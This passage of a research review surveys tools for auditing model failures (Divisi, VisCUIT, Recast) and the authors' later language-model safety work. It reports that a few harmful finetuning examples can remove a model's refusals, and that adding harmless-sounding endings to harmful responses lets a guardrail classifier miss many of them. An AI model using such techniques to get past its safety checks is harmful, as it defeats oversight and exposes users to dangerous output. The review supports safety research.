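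Divisi removes two of Visual Auditor's main limits. Its rules can have three or more features, and its search extends the highest-scoring rules, whereas Slice Finder does not subdivide the slices it flags. Divisi can therefore report both a broad group and a worse-performing group inside it. However, its search may miss some groups. In a dataset with thousands of features, a rule whose features look harmless individually may not rank in the top 50.

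Sivaraman and colleagues compared Divisi with an exhaustive search similar to Slice Finder's. Running times were similar on census data with 12 features and airline data with 22. On 200,000 restaurant and business reviews with 2,000 features, Divisi was up to 100 times faster.

Users can also re-rank the results instantly by changing the weights of several criteria, including the error rate, the share of all errors that a subgroup contains, its size and the simplicity of its rule. One criterion, the interaction effect, measures whether a combination of features matters. It is the subgroup's error rate divided by the highest error rate among the broader groups that contain it. If the error rate is 12% overall, 15% for men, 20% for people with doctorates and 30% for men with doctorates, the interaction effect is 30/20 = 1.5. A value above 1 means that every feature in the rule contributes to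 the higher error rate.

Unlike Visual Auditor's, the interface can also request new computations from the notebook. A user can switch off one feature in a rule to see how the error rate changes, write a new rule, or start another search within part of the data.

The Subgroup Map is a scatter plot that places similar records close together. Each bubble stands for one or more records, and a filled bubble represents errors. When the user selects subgroups, colored borders mark their members, and a bubble in two subgroups has a two-colored border. Sivaraman and colleagues write that existing tools do not help users assess overlap and coverage. Visual Auditor's Graph Layout already showed overlap, but not coverage, which is how many of the model's errors fall in the chosen slices. One participant in the Divisi study said that the map showed many errors outside subgroups that had seemed representative.

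Thirteen data scientists took part in that study, in one-hour Zoom sessions that paid $20. They thought aloud while analyzing a survey of 129,880 airline passengers. They first looked for which passengers tended to be dissatisfied, and then for where a model that predicted satisfaction made more errors than average. Nine had analyzed subgroups before, but none had used a specialized tool.

Some results contradicted participants' expectations. Four had expected flight delays to be a major complaint among dissatisfied passengers, and one of them wrote a rule to confirm that other complaints mattered more. Another edited rules and found that in-flight service mattered less to economy passengers. Nine people used the map, mostly those with more experience of subgroup analysis, but six participants found it hard to understand at first.

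This study shows more clearly how people work than the Visual Auditor study did, because it set specific tasks and two researchers systematically coded what participants said. It still had no comparison tool because, according to Sivaraman and colleagues, data scientists have no standard alternative. They leave it to future work to check whether such findings lead to better models or a better understanding of the data.

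Five participants wondered whether some subgroups reflected chance or spurious correlations. Divisi searches one part of the data and shows performance on another, which guards against subgroups that look bad only in the part searched. But re-ranking uses the displayed figures, so chance can still mislead a user who repeatedly picks the most extreme subgroup.

### From locating a failure to correcting it

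Visual Auditor and Divisi help users find where a model fails, but not which training data caused the failure. In *Model Slicing for Responsible AI*, Godfrey, Golab and colleagues (2025) surveyed 12 slicing methods, including some that look for the cause. Two, FUME and GOPHER, estimate how the gap between groups would change if the model were trained without a given slice of its data. For example, if the records of federal employees wrongly listed household income as personal income, and most of these employees were men, a model might overestimate men's pay. Removing that slice would narrow the gap, which would point to the faulty records.

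The survey also covers a kind of bias that error rates don't measure. In its example of 16 loan applicants, the model is right about all seven women but only six of the nine men. Yet the rejected women would need to raise their incomes by an average of 45.2 units to get a loan, and the rejected men by only 24.9. A display of underperforming slices would highlight the men but not show the women's disadvantage.

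Some evidence suggests that correcting slices can improve a model. Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025) built *VISLIX*, a tool for models that detect objects in images. It clusters a model's errors by visual similarity, and language models write an explanation of each cluster. Users can edit the explanations, select their own clusters or search for a suspected problem by describing it. The developers cited the inconsistent descriptions in the study by Johnson and colleagues as one reason for adding written explanations.

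Six industry experts in driver assistance and automated driving, none of them coauthors, tried the tool for 30 minutes each. They praised it, but two found the explanations superficial. Some explanations were also wrong. According to one explanation, a dog detector failed because it mistook towels and pillows for parts of a dog, but the more likely problem was that these objects hid part of the dog.

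The search function has a weakness similar to the one that Johnson and colleagues found. One expert suspected that snow hindered the detection of cars and selected 13 errors by searching for snowy scenes. The tool showed a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27, which imply only three correct detections. Because the tool starts from errors and adds only the correct detections that look similar to them, it can make performance in snow seem worse than it is.

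To improve a model that detects people, Yan and colleagues then selected training images that resembled eight slices three of the experts had saved, and trained the model on them for one more round. Mean average precision, a summary score between 0 and 1, rose from 0.754 to between 0.785 and 0.788, depending on how they selected the images. Another round on the original training data lowered it to 0.727, so extra training alone does not explain the gain. The gain may be smaller on new images, because the slices came from the validation images that the researchers seem to have used to measure it. The experiment covered only one model.

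Linking the discovery of slices to the correction of model errors remains an open problem. *CB-SLICE* (2026), a method that explains image slices through the concepts a model has learned, leaves this to future work. The paper distinguishes slices where the model misidentifies a concept from those where it identifies each concept correctly but the combination is rare, which could help in choosing a remedy.

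Other recent work focuses on finding the right groups. *FairTree* (2026), like Slice Finder, searches the recorded features for groups on which a model performs differently. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports a test on data with two planted artifacts. The search had no information about the artifacts, but it isolated all four combinations of them and revealed performance gaps that analyzing one artifact at a time had missed. This confirms that such a search can find intersectional failures, but the experiment did not test what people would conclude from them.

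Automated searches also depend on their data. *GH-ESD* (2025), which presents another method for images, notes that statistics may not reveal a failure that is rare in the test set. It suggests that progress will require combining automated search more closely with human reasoning.

Godfrey and colleagues listed language models as an open problem, partly because free text has no ready-made features to divide it by. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, instead asked an annotator whether selected errors belonged to the same slice. They tested this on toxic comment detection, using slices that people had already defined. The best strategies selected the cases where the program was least certain. On several slices, these strategies reached competitive accuracy with only 2% to 10% of the available labels.

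By 2026, researchers were also using slices to compare and maintain language models. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) lets users rank many models by the kinds of tasks that matter to them. *CASPER* (2026) uses slices to prioritize retesting after a system built on a language model changes.

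## Chau's auditing work from image classifiers to language models, 2022 to 2026

In June 2022, four months before they presented Visual Auditor, Chau and Zijie Wang presented *VisCUIT*, a "Visual Auditor for Bias in CNN Image Classifier" (Lee, Hoffman and colleagues, 2022). The two tools are easy to confuse because of their similar names. CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, are a common type of image classifier. VisCUIT shows which groups of images a CNN classifies poorly, then examines the network's internals to find the cause.

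Slice Finder and Visual Auditor need data with named features, such as sex and education. Many image datasets record only the correct label for each image, so they have no such features for grouping the images. VisCUIT therefore takes its groups from UDIS, a method that VisCUIT co-developer Judy Hoffman and other researchers published in 2021.

### How VisCUIT finds and pairs groups of images

A CNN reduces each image to a list of numbers, called a feature vector, and its last layer uses that vector to make the prediction. UDIS clusters images with similar vectors and keeps the clusters on which the model's accuracy is less than half its overall accuracy. In the demonstration, a network that judges whether celebrities in photographs are smiling is right 92.1% of the time, so UDIS keeps only clusters with accuracy below about 46%. This cutoff is strict for a yes-or-no question, since random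 guessing would be right half the time. UDIS would leave out a cluster with 70% accuracy, although the model does 22 percentage points worse on it than overall.

When the user selects a failing group, VisCUIT displays the most similar group on which the model does well. It averages the feature vectors in each group and picks the well-performing group whose average is closest. Since the network represents the two groups similarly, the remaining differences may help explain the errors. In one example, the model's accuracy is 36.4% on the failing group and 86.1% on the matched group. The second figure is still six percentage points below the model's overall accuracy, so Visual Auditor would not count the matched group as overperforming.

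Two confusion matrices, tables that count each kind of right and wrong answer, appear below the images. Clicking an image opens a heat map made with Grad-CAM, a standard technique for marking the parts of a picture that mattered most to the classification.

### From a failing group to particular neurons

VisCUIT then compares how the two groups activate the network's neurons, the small units that respond to patterns in an image:

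1. For each image, it records the highest activation of each neuron anywhere in the picture.
2. In each layer, it selects the most active neurons, in order, until their activations add up to more than 3% of the layer's total.
3. It scores each neuron by the share of a group's images for which step 2 selected it. A neuron selected for 18 of 20 images scores 0.9.
4. It sorts the neurons into three columns, for those that reach a threshold in the failing group only, in the well-performing group only, or in both.

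The comparison depends on the threshold, which the user can set anywhere from 0.5 to 1. A neuron that scores 0.9 in the failing group and 0.6 in the other belongs to both groups at a threshold of 0.5, but only to the failing group at 0.7.

To suggest what a neuron responds to, the program finds the ten images in the dataset that activate it most. It cuts 32 small squares from each, runs all 320 through the network and displays the ten that activate the neuron most. If they all show mouths, the user can infer that the neuron detects mouths.

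Several neurons often respond to the same thing, so hovering over a neuron highlights others with similar squares. To measure this similarity, Lee and colleagues trained a second network on 10,000 pairs of squares from the same neuron and 10,000 pairs from different neurons.

### What the two VisCUIT examples establish

For the demonstration, the researchers deliberately biased the data so that black hair and smiling appeared together more often. An imaginary user who suspects that the model has learned this shortcut notices that several failing groups consist of people with black hair. In one of them, the model often labels unsmiling people as smiling. The heat maps mark the forehead, near the hair, in this group and the mouth in its well-performing partner. The neurons point to the same two areas. VisCUIT makes the planted bias visible, although the user in this example already knew what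 to look for.

In the other example, the user does not know what to expect. A group with 40% accuracy has no obvious common feature. The model answers "not smiling" for every image in it, so the 60% it gets wrong must be smiling. The heat maps highlight the background, and neurons active only for this group respond to text and to textures that don't belong to faces. Brightening the pictures reveals lettering and colored stripes behind the people, and the user concludes that the model fails on smiling athletes in stadiums.

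This hypothesis is plausible, but the example doesn't test it. UDIS selected the group's images partly because the model had low accuracy on them, so they may not represent all photographs of smiling athletes in stadiums. Johnson and colleagues later found this problem with other image slices. The neurons that respond to text may also be active without causing the errors. The researchers could have tested this by switching those neurons off, or replacing the backgrounds, and checking whether the model then recognized the smiles. They also report no trial with real users.

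The two tools compare as follows:

| | Visual Auditor | VisCUIT |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Tables with named features | Images with a correct answer for each |
| Definition of a group | A rule with one or two feature values | A cluster of similar images, without a rule |
| Groups for comparison | Overperforming slices, from which the user chooses | The nearest well-performing cluster, chosen automatically |
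| Explanation of errors | None | Heat maps, neurons and image squares |
| Access to the model | Its predictions | Its internal activations |
| Trial with users | Four people at Fiddler | None |

Visual Auditor shows users exactly who belongs to a failing group but not why the model fails on it, while VisCUIT gives clues about the cause but leaves users to guess what the images have in common. Visual Auditor's search needs only predictions and correct answers, so an auditor could use it on a company's model without access to the model's internals. VisCUIT's neuron display requires that access.

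### Recast, the notebook papers and Fiddler

Chau's group had also built an auditing tool for people affected by a model. *RECAST* (Wright, Shaikh and colleagues, 2021) presents a text editor that shows a detection model's toxicity score for a comment, underlines the words the model weights most heavily, and suggests alternatives. Users can change a word and see how the score changes, so people without technical training can probe the kind of model that online platforms use to remove comments.

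The group also continued its work on notebooks, but this work draws little on Visual Auditor's search or displays. *NOVA*, a paper by Wang and colleagues in the group on converting web tools for notebooks, uses GAM Changer as its main example. GAM Changer lets data scientists and domain experts, such as physicians, edit the weights of an easily interpreted type of model. Users of its web version could inspect only one feature at a time, so they had to arrange several browser windows to compare features. In a notebook, they could open the tool in several cells.

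*SuperNOVA*, a review that appeared at the CHI conference in 2024, cites Visual Auditor as an example of one-way communication, a model evaluation tool, and a web application converted with NOVA. Wang and colleagues also identify a wider trend of putting responsible AI tools into notebooks, and they give two reasons for it. First, practitioners often have little incentive to check a model for fairness, so they are more likely to do it if they can stay in their usual working environment. Second, teams already share notebooks with designers and managers, who may need to see the results. One example in the review is Farsight, which warns developers about possible harms while they write prompts for a language model. Wang also led that project, but Chau was not an author. Wang and colleagues note that few user studies have tested whether notebook visualization tools are effective.

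All four study participants were interested in using Visual Auditor, but Munechika and colleagues do not report that Fiddler built it into its commercial product. In 2023, the company released Fiddler Auditor, a different tool for testing language models.

### From bias tools to language-model safety

On a personal web page, Chau says the group aims to build "scalable, interactive, and trustworthy tools" that help people understand and work with machine-learning models and very large datasets. The research areas listed there include interpretable and safe AI, attacks on machine-learning models, AI education and cybersecurity, but not fairness.

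A January 2026 copy of the page lists Visual Auditor among the publications but not among the highlighted projects, which also omit FairVis and VisCUIT. The highlights include Recast, several projects on language-model safety, and two earlier tools, Summit and NeuroCartography, from which VisCUIT took its methods for scoring and explaining neurons. The list shows that Chau now promotes work that looks inside models more than work that compares groups.

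Seongmin Lee, who led the work on VisCUIT, also led the group's main overview of language-model safety, *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho et al., 2025). The survey, which Chau coauthored, reviews nearly 70 works on explaining language models and making them safer. It covers false statements (hallucinations), harmful output and the prompts that elicit it (jailbreaks), bias, and leaks of private information. It groups methods by the source of the explanation: the training data, the words of the prompt, the model's internal activations, or the model's own account of its reasoning.

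Many of these methods can also change the model. For example, researchers can average a model's internal activations over harmful examples and over harmless ones, and subtract one average from the other:

direction = average activation (harmful) − average activation (harmless)

If the model represents harmfulness along this direction, shifting its activations the opposite way while it generates text can make its answers safer. Other methods suppress individual neurons or remove parts of the network. These methods all change a model's behavior, whereas Visual Auditor only locates failures.

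Other recent papers from the group concern finetuning, the further training of a finished model on new examples, often a customer's own. As few as ten harmful examples can make a model stop refusing dangerous requests. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) made random changes of increasing size to the weights of four open models. The models stayed about as safe as before up to a certain distance from their original weights, then abruptly became much less safe. They call the safe region a "safety basin" and found that harmful finetuning moves a model out of it. The unmodified models all refused at least 97.5% of 520 harmful requests, but their basins differed in width and depth, so a high refusal rate is a poor guide to how well a model's safety will survive finetuning.

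Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shape it Up!*, proposed a way to limit the damage. Using a separate guardrail model to label each training example and discard the unsafe ones can fail when only part of a response is harmful. When the researchers added a harmless-sounding ending to harmful responses, the share that one guardrail missed rose from 3% to 34%. Their method instead runs the guardrail at successive points in each response. The higher the guardrail's estimated chance that the response is safe, the more training imitates the text rather than keeping the model close to its original behavior.

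### What carries over from the bias tools

The survey covers only language models that generate text, and its main text does not discuss Visual Auditor or VisCUIT. VisCUIT's way of explaining neurons does carry over to language models, whose neurons researchers also interpret by collecting the inputs that activate them most. Lee and colleagues warn that many of these neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so a display like VisCUIT's would be harder to read. One remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the activations into a much longer list of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Each unit is meant to represent a single concept.

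The survey also describes causal tests that VisCUIT lacks. In a knockout, researchers disable part of a network and see whether its behavior changes. In activation patching, they run the model on one input, replace some of its activations with those from another input, and measure how the output changes. If replacing a few activations turns a false answer into a true one, the replaced activations helped cause the error, which high activity alone would not establish.

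Visual Auditor's search for slices is harder to apply to language models, because a free-text conversation often has neither named features nor a single correct answer. Lee and colleagues limit their survey to direct harm and misuse, excluding general performance problems, whereas Visual Auditor flags any sufficiently large performance gap, whether or not it harms anyone. Bias is one of the survey's four concerns, but unlike Visual Auditor, the survey does not address which combinations of features define the groups that a model serves worst.

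Both lines of work depend on people interpreting what a tool shows them. Lee and colleagues write that researchers have barely explored how to present explanations to people making safety-critical decisions, and that misleading explanations can make people too trusting. They call for standard tests of whether explanations are reliable.

Of the group's auditing tools discussed here, Recast has the most extensive user evaluation. Wright and colleagues asked 50 people to edit four toxic comments in an ordinary text editor and then four others with Recast. Afterwards, 80% agreed the tool helped them understand how the model labels comments. One participant found that an affectionate sentence containing a swear word scored 100% for toxicity, while a sentence hoping someone would not wake up the next day scored 2%.

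The model still classified 9.9% of the comments as toxic after ordinary editing, but only 2.4% after editing with Recast. However, 1,458 other people who compared the edited versions rated the comments edited with Recast as more toxic, on average, than those edited without it. The participants who edited the comments had all used the ordinary editor first, so practice or fatigue may have affected the comparison. Even so, they had learned to avoid the model's toxic label without making their comments less toxic to human readers.
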